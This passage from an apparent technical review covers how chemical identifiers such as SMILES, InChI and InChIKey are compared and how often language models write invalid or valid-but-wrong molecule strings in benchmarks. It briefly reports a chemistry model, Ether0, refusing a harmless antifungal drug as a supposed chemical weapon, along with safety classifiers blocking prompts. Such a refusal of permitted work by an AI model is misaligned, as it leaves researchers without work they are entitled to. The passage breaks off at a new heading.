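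Canonical SMILES can also change between versions of the same toolkit. RDKit's *Backwards incompatible changes* states that release 2022.09 changed how canonicalization uses chirality (the handedness of atoms), so its canonical SMILES can differ from earlier ones. A later release changed the strings for molecules with "enhanced stereochemistry", a notation for groups of stereocentres. Macinchem's *RDKit updated* (2026) reports that release 2026.03 fixed a significant number of known canonicalization problems. A reference string stored under an older release may therefore not match the string that a newer release generates for the same molecule.

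Mixing versions causes false mismatches rather than false matches. Two identical strings describe the same molecule, provided that the same toolkit reads both, but two different strings may also describe the same molecule. The safest approach is to keep the original strings and rewrite both sides with one installed version and the same settings when comparing them. The settings matter because RDKit can also write "non-isomeric" SMILES, which leave out stereochemistry and isotopes.

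O'Boyle proposed a common standard, Universal SMILES, that takes atom numbers from InChI and adds fixed rules for traversing the molecule. InChI is a separate identifier that all toolkits can generate with the same software. For ethanol written as `OCC`, InChI numbers the atoms from the end carbon to the oxygen, so the output is `CCO`. In his test on 1.1 million ChEMBL compounds, the method worked for 99.79% and failed for roughly 2,300.

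One difficulty was that InChI ignores some details that SMILES records. The hydrogen oxalate ion has two acid groups, only one of which has lost its hydrogen. With its standard settings, InChI treats the two groups as equivalent, so the atom numbering depended on the input and the ion got two different "canonical" strings. O'Boyle solved this by switching on an InChI option that fixes the hydrogen in place.

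### InChI and its layers

Steve Heller and Steve Stein of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed InChI, the International Chemical Identifier, in 1999. They developed it with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), and the first version appeared in 2005. Depth-First's *InChI Canonicalization Algorithm* (2006) pointed out that nobody had formally published the algorithm. The lack of a formal publication has caused less trouble for InChI than for SMILES, because RDKit, Open Babel and other toolkits all use the same open-source InChI code.

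The software first normalizes the structure, which means removing differences that come only from how somebody drew it. It then numbers the atoms canonically and writes the result as a series of layers separated by slashes. The InChI of L-alanine is:

`InChI=1S/C3H7NO2/c1-2(4)3(5)6/h2H,4H2,1H3,(H,5,6)/t2-/m0/s1`

The `1S` stands for version 1 of the standard InChI. After the formula, the `/c` part lists the connections. Atom 1 (the methyl carbon) is bonded to atom 2 (the central carbon), which is also bonded to atom 4 (the nitrogen) and atom 3 (the acid carbon). Atom 3 is bonded to the two oxygens, 5 and 6. The `/h` part places the hydrogens: one on atom 2, two on atom 4 and three on atom 1. The final `(H,5,6)` means that atoms 5 and 6 share one hydrogen.

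InChI does not record double bonds directly, but its record of the hydrogens is usually enough to infer them. For example, acetic acid and 1,1-ethanediol have the same carbon and oxygen connections, but acetic acid is C2H4O2 and 1,1-ethanediol is C2H6O2.

The parts from `/t` to `/s1` describe the arrangement of the atoms in space. D-alanine has the same InChI except that `/m0` becomes `/m1`. Other molecules need a charge layer (`/q` for net charge and `/p` for hydrogen ions added or removed) or an isotope layer (`/i`). *IUPAC International Chemical Identifier (InChI) Technical Manual* (Stein, Heller and colleagues, 2011) also describes an optional `/f` layer that fixes each mobile hydrogen to one atom. The standard InChI never includes this layer.

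Each layer of an InChI depends only on the layers before it, so two InChIs that match up to a given layer describe structures that match to that level of detail. For example, a grader can tell from the InChIs of L- and D-alanine that the two molecules have the same atoms and connections and differ only in their spatial arrangement. With canonical SMILES, the grader would need further processing to see this.

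### The InChIKey and accidental matches

An InChI can be very long, and search engines tend to break it up at the punctuation. The InChIKey is a 27-character version for searching. The key for glycine, the simplest amino acid, is `DHMQDGOQFOQNFH-UHFFFAOYSA-N`. Stein and colleagues give its parts:

| Part | Example | What it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| first block, 14 letters | `DHMQDGOQFOQNFH` | formula, connections and hydrogens |
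| second block, 8 letters | `UHFFFAOY` | remaining layers, chiefly stereochemistry and isotopes |
| flag | `S` | standard InChI (`N` for non-standard) |
| version | `A` | InChI version 1 |
| protonation | `N` | no hydrogen ions added or removed |

Neither glycine nor caffeine has stereochemistry or isotope labels, so both keys have `UHFFFAOY` in their second block. If glycine loses a hydrogen ion, the final `N` becomes `M`, and if it gains one, the `N` becomes `O`. The rest of the key stays the same.

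The two blocks are hashes. The software runs each part of the InChI through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits, and keeps 65 bits for the first block and 37 for the second. A hash can't be reversed, so a program needs a lookup table to find the structure for a key. A small change in the structure gives an unrelated block, so similar keys don't indicate similar molecules.

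Because an InChIKey is a hash, a wrong letter in one that a language model writes from memory doesn't show what is wrong with the molecule. It is better to compute the key from the model's SMILES. Some invented keys are easy to spot, though, because the encoding does not use E as the first letter. Pletnev, Erin and colleagues (2012), in *InChIKey collision resistance*, counted the letters in about a million keys and found none that began with E.

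Two different molecules can have the same hash by accident, which is called a collision. Suppose a program checks a million molecules against a list of 1,000 compounds, and none of the million is on the list or has the same connections as a compound on it. That makes 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 10⁹ comparisons. The first block has 2⁶⁵, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁹, possible values. The chance of at least one accidental match is therefore about

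10⁹ ÷ (3.7 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹,

or 1 in 37 billion. For both blocks together, with 65 + 37 = 102 bits, it is about 2.0 × 10⁻²², or 1 in 5 × 10²¹. Stein and colleagues give the same two probabilities for adding one compound to a collection of a billion, which also takes 10⁹ comparisons.

A stereoisomer of a listed compound has the same first InChIKey block by design, so only the 37 bits of the second block distinguish the two compounds. The chance that the second blocks match by accident is 1 in 2³⁷, or about 1 in 137 billion, for each pair.

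Collisions are much more likely within a large database, because every entry can collide with every other. A billion compounds make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shares a first block by accident is 1.3%.

These estimates assume that the hashes behave like random numbers, and Pletnev and colleagues tested whether they do. For the second block, they generated all 67,108,864 stereoisomers of spongistatin I, a complex natural product. They found 16,565 collisions, close to the theoretical expectation of 16,384. Testing the first block directly would have required about 100 billion keys, so they instead generated more than 30 billion structures and checked how often short letter sequences appeared in the keys. These frequencies also agreed with theory.

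They also mention a collision in the first block, reported in 2011, between an alcohol and a ketone with branched chains of 50 and 56 carbons. The report did not explain the cause. For a list of ordinary small molecules, an accidental match is far less likely than an error in the list or in the model's string.

### What counts as the same molecule

The more common problem is that the identifiers differ in which structures they treat as the same. The table compares standard InChIKeys, the first block of the InChIKey alone, and canonical SMILES that include stereochemistry and isotopes. The toolkit makes no other changes to the structures before writing the identifiers.

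| Pair | Canonical SMILES | Full InChIKey | First block |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-alanine and D-alanine (stereoisomers) | different | different | same |
| L-alanine and alanine with no stereochemical mark | different | different | same |
| water, `O`, and heavy water, `[2H]O[2H]` (isotopes) | different | different | same |
| acetic acid, `CC(=O)O`, and acetate, `CC(=O)[O-]` (charge) | different | different, last letter only | same |
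| glycine, `NCC(=O)O`, and its form with two opposite charges, `[NH3+]CC(=O)[O-]` | different | same | same |
| acetic acid and sodium acetate, `CC(=O)[O-].[Na+]` (salt) | different | different | different |
| sodium acetate as two ions and as one bonded structure, `CC(=O)O[Na]` | different | same | same |
| 2-pyridone, `O=c1cccc[nH]1`, and 2-hydroxypyridine, `Oc1ccccn1` (tautomers) | different | same | same |
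| acetone, `CC(=O)C`, and its enol, `CC(O)=C` (tautomers) | different | different | different |

Canonical SMILES is the strictest test because it keeps the structure as written and so distinguishes every pair. Under Cai and colleagues' rule, a model's answer of 2-hydroxypyridine would count as wrong if the reference was 2-pyridone, although the two forms interconvert in solution.

InChI merges these two because of its rule for mobile hydrogens, which covers hydrogens that move between nitrogen, oxygen, sulfur, selenium and tellurium. Here the hydrogen moves between the nitrogen and the oxygen while the double bonds rearrange, so the standard InChI records that the two atoms share a hydrogen, as it does for the oxygens in alanine. In acetone, the hydrogen moves between oxygen and carbon, so the two forms have different standard InChIs. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the rules also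 miss some other cases, including a pair of charged structures that should have the same InChI but don't.

The two rows for sodium acetate match because InChI breaks the bond between sodium and oxygen before it numbers the atoms, which turns both drawings into the same pair of ions. The sodium stays in the formula, so the first block differs from that of acetic acid. A search for acetic acid by its first block will therefore find acetate but not sodium acetate.

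The first block of the InChIKey is useful when an answer leaves out the stereochemistry. For example, `NC(C)C(=O)O` matches the reference for L-alanine only in this block. But D-alanine also matches there, as does alanine with a heavy carbon isotope. A match in the first block alone means that the molecules have the same connections, and the grader has to compare the strings to see what differs.

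### Standardization and its price

A grader who wants to treat more of these pairs as the same can standardize the structures, rewriting them by fixed rules before comparing them. Typical rules remove the metal ion from a salt, neutralize charges, choose one tautomer or delete stereochemical marks.

PubChem, a large public database of chemicals run by the US National Institutes of Health, keeps each contributor's structure in a database called Substance and a standardized version in another called Compound. *PubChem chemical structure standardization* (Hähnke, Kim and Bolton, 2018) describes the nine steps of this process. The first four check the elements, hydrogens, functional groups and valences. Later steps choose a tautomer, place the double bonds in aromatic rings and clean up the stereochemistry.

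Of about 105 million structures, the procedure rejected 0.36%, mostly for impossible valences, and changed 44% of those it accepted. The number of unique structures fell from 53.6 million to 45.8 million, so about one in seven structures previously counted as distinct was another version of a molecule already in the set. For example, the procedure merged 153 entries for guanine, one of the bases in DNA, into one compound.

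These merges depend on PubChem's choices. When Hähnke and colleagues converted each InChI back into a structure, 60% of the results differed from PubChem's standardized form, mainly because the two systems prefer different tautomers. They also cite earlier estimates that tautomerism affects anywhere from 0.5% to more than 67% of the structures in a database. Because this range is so wide, "after tautomer standardization" means little unless the report names the software. A comparison also fails unless both sides have gone through the same procedure.

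Each merge removes some false mismatches but creates some false matches. For example, removing the sodium ion from sodium acetate, `CC(=O)[O-].[Na+]`, leaves acetate, and neutralizing acetate gives acetic acid, `CC(=O)O`. This helps if the question is which organic acid a product contains, because a chemist would accept either the salt or the acid. But a common laboratory buffer is a mixture of acetic acid and sodium acetate, and it keeps the acidity steady only because it contains both. Standardization turns both ingredients into acetic acid, so a model that listed acetic acid twice and left out the sodium acetate would get full marks.

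Merging tautomers is usually safer, because forms such as 2-pyridone and 2-hydroxypyridine interconvert on their own, but it gives a false match if the question is which form dominates in a given solvent. Deleting stereochemical marks allows a match when the writer omitted them, but it also accepts D-alanine in place of L-alanine. Deleting isotope labels makes heavy water match ordinary water.

The right rules depend on the question, so it makes sense to compare the structures in stages. A program can first compare the canonical SMILES without any standardization, then apply one rule at a time to both structures and record which rule produced the match. D-alanine given for L-alanine would match only after the program deleted the stereochemical marks, so the grader would know that the model got the stereochemistry wrong. Dimethyl ether given for ethanol would not match under any of the rules.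 The program should also keep the original strings, as PubChem does, because nobody can recover the sodium or the stereochemistry from the standardized form.

The rules must also suit the list. If a control list names an acid and also covers its salts, removing the metal ion helps match the salts to the acid. If the list names only one stereoisomer, deleting the stereochemistry marks also flags stereoisomers it doesn't cover. A family entry covers every compound that fits a structural description, so it has no single canonical SMILES or InChIKey to match.

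## Benchmark tests: how often models write invalid or wrong strings

To measure how often a model writes the wrong molecule, a researcher has to know the right one. The usual test gives the model a description or a systematic name, asks for a SMILES string, and compares the answer with a stored reference. For example, "a chain of three carbons with a hydroxyl group on the middle one" describes propan-2-ol. `CC(O)C` and `OC(C)C` are correct, `CCCO` is valid but wrong because the hydroxyl group is at the end of the chain, and `CC(OC` is invalid. A model that gave these four answers would have a validity rate of 75% and an exact-match rate of 50%.

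The gap between the two rates predates today's chatbots. In 2018, researchers tested an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a string into a set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the string from them. Of its 1,000 outputs, 494 were valid but wrong. In 2022, Edwards and colleagues introduced MolT5, a model that translates between molecules and written descriptions, and reported both its validity and exact-match rates.

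Early descriptions of molecules were often too vague for a fair exact-match test. Cai and colleagues point out that these descriptions mostly covered a compound's properties and effects and gave only a rough idea of its structure. For example, many molecules fit "a fatty alcohol with antiviral activity", but an exact-match test accepts only one.

### Tests with complete descriptions

Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by using descriptions that each fit only one molecule. Their main test set has 1,972 molecules from PubChem. Molecules in the full dataset, MolLangData, average about 26 non-hydrogen atoms, and their descriptions average 261 words. GPT-5.2 wrote the descriptions, and chemists and language models checked those in the test set.

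Cai and colleagues also used 400 expert-written descriptions from an earlier benchmark, MolLangBench, which has a core set and an extended set of 200 each. According to Georgia Tech's *AI Falls Short on 'Simple' Chemistry Tasks, New Study Finds*, the benchmark tests how well models recognize, edit and generate molecular structures. They used only the generation task.

The benchmark covered 16 general-purpose models. Most ran at medium reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much text a model generates before answering. GLM-5.2 ran at high effort, and two other models had no adjustable level. A program extracted the SMILES from each response. A string counted as an exact match if its atoms, bonds, charges, isotopes and stereochemistry all agreed with the reference.

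The validity rate (V) and the exact-match rate (E) give two further figures:

- The valid-but-wrong share is V − E. It is the share of all answers that pass the toolkit's checks but describe another molecule.
- The chance that a valid string is wrong is 1 − E/V. It leaves out the invalid answers, so it is the figure a grader needs after a string has passed.

For the 200 descriptions in the extended set, GPT-5 wrote 152 valid strings (76.0%), and 112 of its answers (56.0%) were exact matches. The other 40 valid strings described the wrong molecule. They made up 20.0% of all answers and 26.3% of the valid strings. The table gives the same calculation for nine of the models. Its last column shows the share of each model's errors that were invalid strings, which parsing and sanitization can catch.

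| Model | Valid | Exact match | Valid but wrong | Chance that a valid string is wrong | Share of errors that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.0% | 30.5% | 38.5% | 55.8% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 76.0% | 56.0% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 71.0% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93.5% | 76.0% | 17.5% | 18.7% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.0% | 82.5% | 16.5% | 16.7% | 6% |
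| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 84.0% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.5% | 86.5% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 93.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 95.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 10% |

Validity is a poor indicator of accuracy for models near the top of the table. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same validity rate, but a valid string from Claude Fable 5 was almost three times as likely to be wrong as one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

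### Parsing catches a shrinking part of the errors

GPT-5 failed on 44% of the descriptions in the extended set. It wrote an invalid string for 24% of the descriptions and a valid but wrong one for 20%, so a toolkit alone would have caught just over half of the errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, released 11 months later, failed on only 5% of the descriptions, and it wrote a valid but wrong string for 4.5%.

A valid result is therefore weaker evidence that a string is correct than it used to be. A string from GPT-5 has a 56.0% chance of being correct, which rises to 73.7% if the string parses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance rises only from 95.0% to 95.5%.

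The figures for the best models are based on very few errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made ten mistakes on the extended set, one of which was an invalid string. It got three more molecules right than GPT-5.5 on that set, but GPT-5.5 did better on the core set, with 93.5% exact matches against 88.5%.

On the larger MolLangData test, which gives steadier estimates, invalid strings also fell as a share of errors, from 39% for GPT-5.2 to 31% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for GPT-5.5. Parsing caught that 23% of GPT-5.5's roughly 140 errors, but none of its 13 errors on the extended set. A model's 100% validity on 200 examples is therefore not enough reason for a grader to skip the check.

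Models with similar accuracy can also differ in their mix of errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 had similar exact-match rates on the extended set, but invalid strings made up 6% of Gemini's errors and 28% of GPT-5.4's. A difference in training might explain this.

Cai and colleagues' own small model shows how much training can change the mix. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and first trained it on correct solutions from two larger models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and a program rewards the better ones. Apart from a deduction for very long responses, the rewards were:

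- −1 if the response contained no SMILES
- −0.4 if the SMILES was invalid
- the similarity to the reference (between 0 and 1) plus 0.1 if it was valid, with another 0.4 for an exact match

If the reference is ethanol, `CCO` scores 1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.5. An unclosed ring such as `C1CC` scores −0.4, while a valid string for a molecule with nothing in common with ethanol scores 0.1, so the reward favours even a completely wrong molecule over an invalid string. The table shows the results on the MolLangData test set.

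| Stage | Exact match | Valid but wrong | Invalid or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 12.5% | 14.8% | 72.7% |
| after training on solutions | 59.8% | 24.5% | 15.7% |
| after reinforcement learning | 85.0% | 12.4% | 2.6% |

Invalid or missing strings made up 83% of the model's errors before training and 17% at the end. The valid-but-wrong share rose in the first stage, even as accuracy improved greatly, because the model learned to write acceptable SMILES faster than it learned to write the right molecule. Tracking only validity would have shown an improvement from 27% to 84% but missed the growing number of plausible wrong answers.

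### Most wrong molecules are near misses

Cai and colleagues also report the Tanimoto similarity between the answers and the references. This is the number of different small fragments that two molecules share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two molecules contain 20 different fragments between them and share 14, their similarity is 0.7.

The published averages give an exact match a similarity of 1 and an invalid string 0. It is possible to work backwards from them to the average for the valid-but-wrong strings alone, by subtracting the exact matches and dividing by the valid-but-wrong share. GPT-5's overall average on the extended set was 0.689, so the result is

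(0.689 − 0.560) ÷ 0.200 ≈ 0.64.

The same calculation gives 0.61 for Gemma 4 31B, 0.72 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.74 for Claude Fable 5. So on average, the wrong molecules share most of their fragments with the right ones. These errors are more like writing propan-1-ol for propan-2-ol than writing a random string.

A misplaced group is difficult to spot by eye, and a grader who recognizes the expected rings and side groups in a string may accept it. The score also has little chemical meaning by itself, since moving one group may hardly matter in one compound but completely change the properties of another.

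*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) found a similar gap with shorter and less complete descriptions. GPT-5.4-Mini wrote valid SMILES in 91.6% of cases, but the average similarity was only 0.61. ChemDFM-R-14B, a model specialized in chemistry, reached 97.6% validity and a similarity of 0.68. One of its answers was just a row of `C`s. RDKit accepts such a string as an unbranched hydrocarbon, so it raises the validity rate as much as a correct answer does.

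### How refusals change the rates

Safety classifiers blocked some of the prompts that Cai and colleagues sent to Claude Fable 5. The model answered all 200 prompts in the extended set and 196 in the core set, but only 1,750 of the 1,972 in the MolLangData set. Cai and colleagues left the refusals out of the model's scores and marked the results as partial.

Of the 1,750 answers, 1,736 (99.2%) contained a valid string. Counting the 222 refusals as failures would lower the validity rate to 88.0% (1,736 ÷ 1,972). The model would appear to write worse SMILES than GPT-5.4, even though refusals don't measure how well it knows the notation. However, the 1,750 answered prompts may be easier or harder than the 222 that the classifiers blocked.

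Models can refuse by mistake. Raja and colleagues report that Ether0, another model specialized in chemistry, mistook the antifungal drug pneumocandin for a chemical weapon and refused to continue. A benchmark should therefore report refusals separately from invalid strings, even when all the molecules are harmless.

### Knowing the molecule and writing the string

A model can write a wrong string because it had the wrong molecule or because it made a mistake in writing the right one. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) separated these causes in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* by asking for the same molecules in different formats.

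The MolJSON format lists a molecule's atoms and bonds explicitly. For ethanol, a model could label the atoms C1, C2 and O1 and then list two single bonds, C1–C2 and C2–O1. The atoms can appear in any order, and the format needs no parentheses or ring digits. The model only has to use the same label for an atom each time.

The main test used 9,201 molecules, each with 10 to 30 non-hydrogen atoms and up to three rings. All were new entries in PubChem from October to December 2025, after the GPT-5 models came out, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. GPT-5 received each molecule in one format and had to rewrite it in another without tools. The table shows how often it got exactly the right molecule.

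| Input | To SMILES | To systematic name | To atom-and-bond list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | – | 43.5% | 92.3% |
| Systematic name | 43.7% | – | 71.0% |
| Atom-and-bond list | 48.3% | 50.3% | – |

The bottom row shows that GPT-5 was much better at reading SMILES than at writing it. When given a complete list of atoms and bonds, it wrote the correct SMILES less than half the time. It succeeded in 92.3% of cases in the opposite direction, from SMILES to list.

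The results for systematic names also show that many failures came from the notation. GPT-5 wrote the correct atom-and-bond list for 71.0% of the molecules but the correct SMILES for only 43.7%. For at least 27.3% of the molecules, or about 2,500, it therefore got the list right and the SMILES wrong. These molecules account for at least 48% of the failed SMILES answers, so a wrong SMILES string is weak evidence that the model lacks the information about the structure.

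### Size, rings and empty answers

GPT-5 made more mistakes with larger molecules. For molecules without rings, the accuracy of its SMILES and systematic names fell markedly as the number of atoms grew, while the accuracy of its atom-and-bond lists fell less. Accuracy also fell as the number of rings increased, partly because GPT-5 often misinterpreted the names of fused rings. Runcie and colleagues found no particular structural feature that explained the additional errors in SMILES.

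Another of their tests shows the effect of rings more directly. GPT-5 had to invent a molecule that met a set of conditions, such as the number and size of its rings and the number of bonds between certain atoms. Any molecule that met them all counted as correct. When it answered in SMILES, GPT-5 succeeded in 89% of the tasks without rings, 67% of those with one ring, 64% with two separate rings, 57% with two rings sharing a single atom, and 42% with two fused rings. With atom-and-bond lists, its success rate was at least 90% in every group. The difference may arise because SMILES marks the bond that closes a ring with a pair of matching digits, while a list records it like any other bond.

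Runcie and colleagues sorted the translation answers into four groups: correct, valid but wrong, invalid, and empty. The invalid group includes refusals in words as well as malformed strings. GPT-5 gave a larger share of invalid answers with SMILES than with the other two formats, so they suspected the SMILES syntax itself.

Empty answers have their own group because RDKit accepts empty strings and would otherwise count them as valid. In a smaller test, GPT-5-mini had to write 2,100 InChIs. It left 1,369 answers empty, and another 695 contained text that was not a valid InChI. Of the 36 valid InChIs, 30 were for methane and none was for the right molecule.

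The same test included SELFIES, a notation designed so that any sequence of its symbols describes a possible molecule. This did little good because GPT-5-mini could rarely write the intended molecule in the notation. The model left 1,033 of 2,100 answers empty and wrote 314 without any SELFIES symbols. Some of the other 753 contained symbols that do not exist in the notation. The standard decoder accepted 394 of the 753, and a more lenient setting accepted 512. Only 13 answers described the right molecule, and all 13 molecules were unbranched and had no rings.

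### How far the comparison holds

Runcie and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, so 43.7% is probably not the best it could do. On their earlier benchmark, ChemIQ, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly wrote the products of common reactions as SMILES in 36% of cases at low effort, 51% at medium and 56% at high (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025, *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*).

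The MolJSON test left out molecules with stereochemistry, salts, isotope labels and radicals, which removed several ways of making a mistake. For example, a model could not lose a point for writing D-alanine in place of L-alanine. The published version of MolJSON cannot record stereochemistry, so the test does not show whether the format would keep its advantage if it had to include stereochemistry.

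Raja and colleagues' results also complicate the case for explicit lists. They tested 16 models with nine formats on short descriptions of molecules. GPT-5.4-Mini's average similarity was 0.61 with SMILES but 0.30 with MolJSON. Canonical SMILES was among the best formats for nine of the 16 models and MolJSON for four. Explicit lists did better on other tasks, such as telling similar molecules apart.

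The tests differ in ways that could explain this. Runcie and colleagues used new database entries and had the software enforce the MolJSON layout. Raja and colleagues used an established dataset whose descriptions often contain parts of a compound's systematic name. The training data may have included those compounds with their SMILES, which would let a model recall a string without working out the structure. MolJSON appeared only in 2026, so models could not have memorized many examples of it. If this explanation is right, SMILES works reasonably well for recalling familiar molecules but poorly for writing structures the model has to work out.

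### Why rates differ between tasks

On MolLangBench, GPT-5's exact-match rate was 38.5% on the core set and 56.0% on the extended set, although each set contains 200 expert-written descriptions and Cai and colleagues used the same settings for both. Differences between tasks are therefore likely to be larger.

Exact match depends partly on how much chemistry the question requires. A systematic name or a complete description specifies the molecule, but a question about a reaction product requires the model to work out what the molecule is. The model may then write a valid SMILES string for the wrong product. Validity would be high and exact match low because of errors in the chemistry, not the notation.

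In ChemIQ's hardest questions, models had to work out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which show the surroundings of its hydrogen and carbon atoms. For molecules with at most ten non-hydrogen atoms, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct SMILES in 33% to 94% of cases, depending on how many tokens it could use for reasoning. For larger, drug-like molecules, it solved 10 of 50, even with more detailed spectra.

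Tests of reading and writing SMILES also give different results. ChemIQ asks for the number of bonds on the shortest path between two atoms in a SMILES string. The older o3-mini did far worse when the string began at a random atom than when it was canonical, which suggests that it relied partly on the positions of characters in the text. BLOPIG's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence* reports that GPT-5 answered 99% of these questions correctly. GPT-5 scored 92.2% at low reasoning effort on a similar test in the MolJSON study. However, GPT-5 wrote the correct SMILES from a systematic name in 43.7% of cases, so a good score for reading SMILES does not guarantee good writing.

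Technical problems can be mistaken for chemical errors. DeepSeek R1 often ignored the answer format in ChemIQ, and its overall score rose from 24% to 50% when Runcie and colleagues used a program to extract its answers. Most of that gain came from questions with numerical answers or lists of atoms, but a SMILES string in an unexpected place causes the same problem. On the larger NMR problems, o3-mini at high effort initially returned an answer to only 26 of 50 prompts, and nine still had none after two more attempts. A validity rate that includes such cases partly reflects connection problems or the model's token limit.

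### Models released since September 2026

Two benchmarks from November 2026 cover newer models, but neither gives results directly comparable with the table above. *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. The models received drawings of 300 molecules and had to supply coordinates for every atom. They could run code and inspect their work. Software then checked the elements, bonds, stereochemistry and the arrangement of groups around metal atoms.

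Success rates ranged from 25.0% to 76.0%, and all nine models succeeded on only 29 of the 300 molecules. Performance fell most sharply above about 80 atoms, counting hydrogens. The test is much harder than most SMILES tests because 201 of the molecules contain a metal, and the models averaged 18 percentage points lower on those. The models must also read a drawing correctly and produce a reasonable three-dimensional shape. The results show that newer models still build wrong structures, but the success rates cannot be converted into an error rate for SMILES.

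OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench on 20 November to test how well models read molecular structures, interpret experiments and choose compounds. IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 99 questions drawn from 117 papers and patents. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. On assembling structures, where atoms, bonds and stereochemistry all count, Astra earned 95.4%. These are shares of points, so they may include partial credit and are not exact-match rates.

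One question asked the models to join a central structure and two side groups while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, making a ring of 15 atoms instead of 18. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna also failed all ten, producing two separate pieces.

A validity check would miss both kinds of error, as a simpler molecule shows. If the answer should be cyclohexane, `C1CCCCC1`, a model that leaves out one carbon writes `C1CCCC1`, which is cyclopentane. A model that breaks the ring into two pieces might write `CCC.CCC`, which is two molecules of propane. RDKit accepts both strings.

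GPT-5.6 Sol had an exact-match rate of 95.0% on the extended set of MolLangBench, yet it failed this question ten times out of ten. Its errors are evidently not spread evenly across molecules. A low average error rate gives little protection when a question involves a structure the model consistently gets wrong, and asking again may produce the same mistake.

### Error rates in hazardous answers

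None of these tests measures how often models write wrong SMILES in answers about hazardous chemicals. The closest match would be a question that asks the model to convert a name, but even there the error rate depends on the compound. Runcie and colleagues deliberately chose new database entries, so their error rates could be far too high for a well-known compound, whose SMILES a model may have seen thousands of times and may copy without error. For an obscure or newly designed compound, their rates could be about right or too low.

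The molecules also differ in size. Cai and colleagues' averages come from molecules with about 26 non-hydrogen atoms, and a model that often fails on those may make no errors on molecules with five. Refusals add another uncertainty, because a model or its safety classifiers may block many hazardous questions. The error rate on the remaining answers may differ from the rate the model would have if it answered everything.

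Access to software could also change these results. Runcie and colleagues did not allow their models to use tools, but a model that can run RDKit could test each string and replace the invalid ones before it answers. The measured validity rate would then be close to 100%, and nearly all the remaining errors would be valid but wrong strings.

A grader can estimate a model's error rate with harmless questions that resemble the real ones. The molecules should have similar sizes and ring systems and be about equally well known, and the model should run with the same reasoning effort and tools.

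## Repair experiments: what happens when invalid strings are corrected

A grader who finds an invalid SMILES string can reject it or try to correct it first. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which correction looks harmless. A language model had to write the SMILES for tetralin (a benzene ring fused to a second six-membered ring) with methyl groups at positions 1, 1 and 6. It answered `CC1=CC2=C(C=C1)C(CCC2)(C)C)`, which has three opening parentheses and four closing ones. Deleting the final parenthesis gives a correct SMILES string for the requested molecule.

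However, the string doesn't show which closing parenthesis is the extra one. Deleting any of the four gives a string that obeys the bonding rules:

| Deleted | Resulting string | Molecule |
|---|---|---|
| first | `CC1=CC2=C(C=C1C(CCC2)(C)C)` | a benzene ring with a four-carbon chain bridging its opposite sides |
| second | `CC1=CC2=C(C=C1)C(CCC2(C)C)` | 1,1,7-trimethyltetralin |
| third | `CC1=CC2=C(C=C1)C(CCC2)(CC)` | 1-ethyl-6-methyltetralin |
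| fourth | `CC1=CC2=C(C=C1)C(CCC2)(C)C` | 1,1,6-trimethyltetralin, the correct answer |

All four have the formula C13H18. A grader who knows the expected answer will delete the fourth parenthesis and may not notice the other options. A program that reads from left to right and skips any unmatched closing parenthesis also deletes the fourth, without knowing the answer.

### Correctors trained on broken strings

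Schoenmaker and colleagues, whose six error classes appear above, trained a neural network to repair SMILES, using about 1.3 million pairs of broken and correct strings. They made the pairs by adding errors to the SMILES of molecules from a database of drug-like compounds. For new strings broken in the same way, the network produced a valid string 93% of the time and the original molecule 78% of the time, so about one in six of its valid repairs (1 − 78/93) was the wrong molecule. It also changed 14% of the strings that were already valid, so it should only receive strings that have failed validation.

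Real errors were harder to repair. The first version made between 35% and 80% of the invalid strings from four molecule generators valid. Training on strings with 12 errors each raised this to between 62% and 95%. But the new version restored the original molecule in only 70.5% of the strings with a single error. Schoenmaker and colleagues cite earlier work on correcting text, which found that a network makes more changes if it has been trained to treat its input as unreliable. For the generators' strings, only validity could be measured, because there was no known correct molecule to compare the repairs with.

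In *ChemFixer*, Park, Song and Lee (2025) collected more realistic errors by having a generator copy known molecules and keeping its failures, so that each invalid string had a known target. Their corrector repaired between 46% and 72% of the invalid strings from six generators. In one published case, the original molecule has an ethyl group attached to a sulfur atom, and the corrected one has a second sulfur in place of one of the ethyl carbons. Park and colleagues present the result as a possible new drug candidate. That is reasonable in drug discovery, where a new molecule can be useful even if nobody intended it, but a grader would have to mark it as wrong.

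### Asking a language model to fix the string

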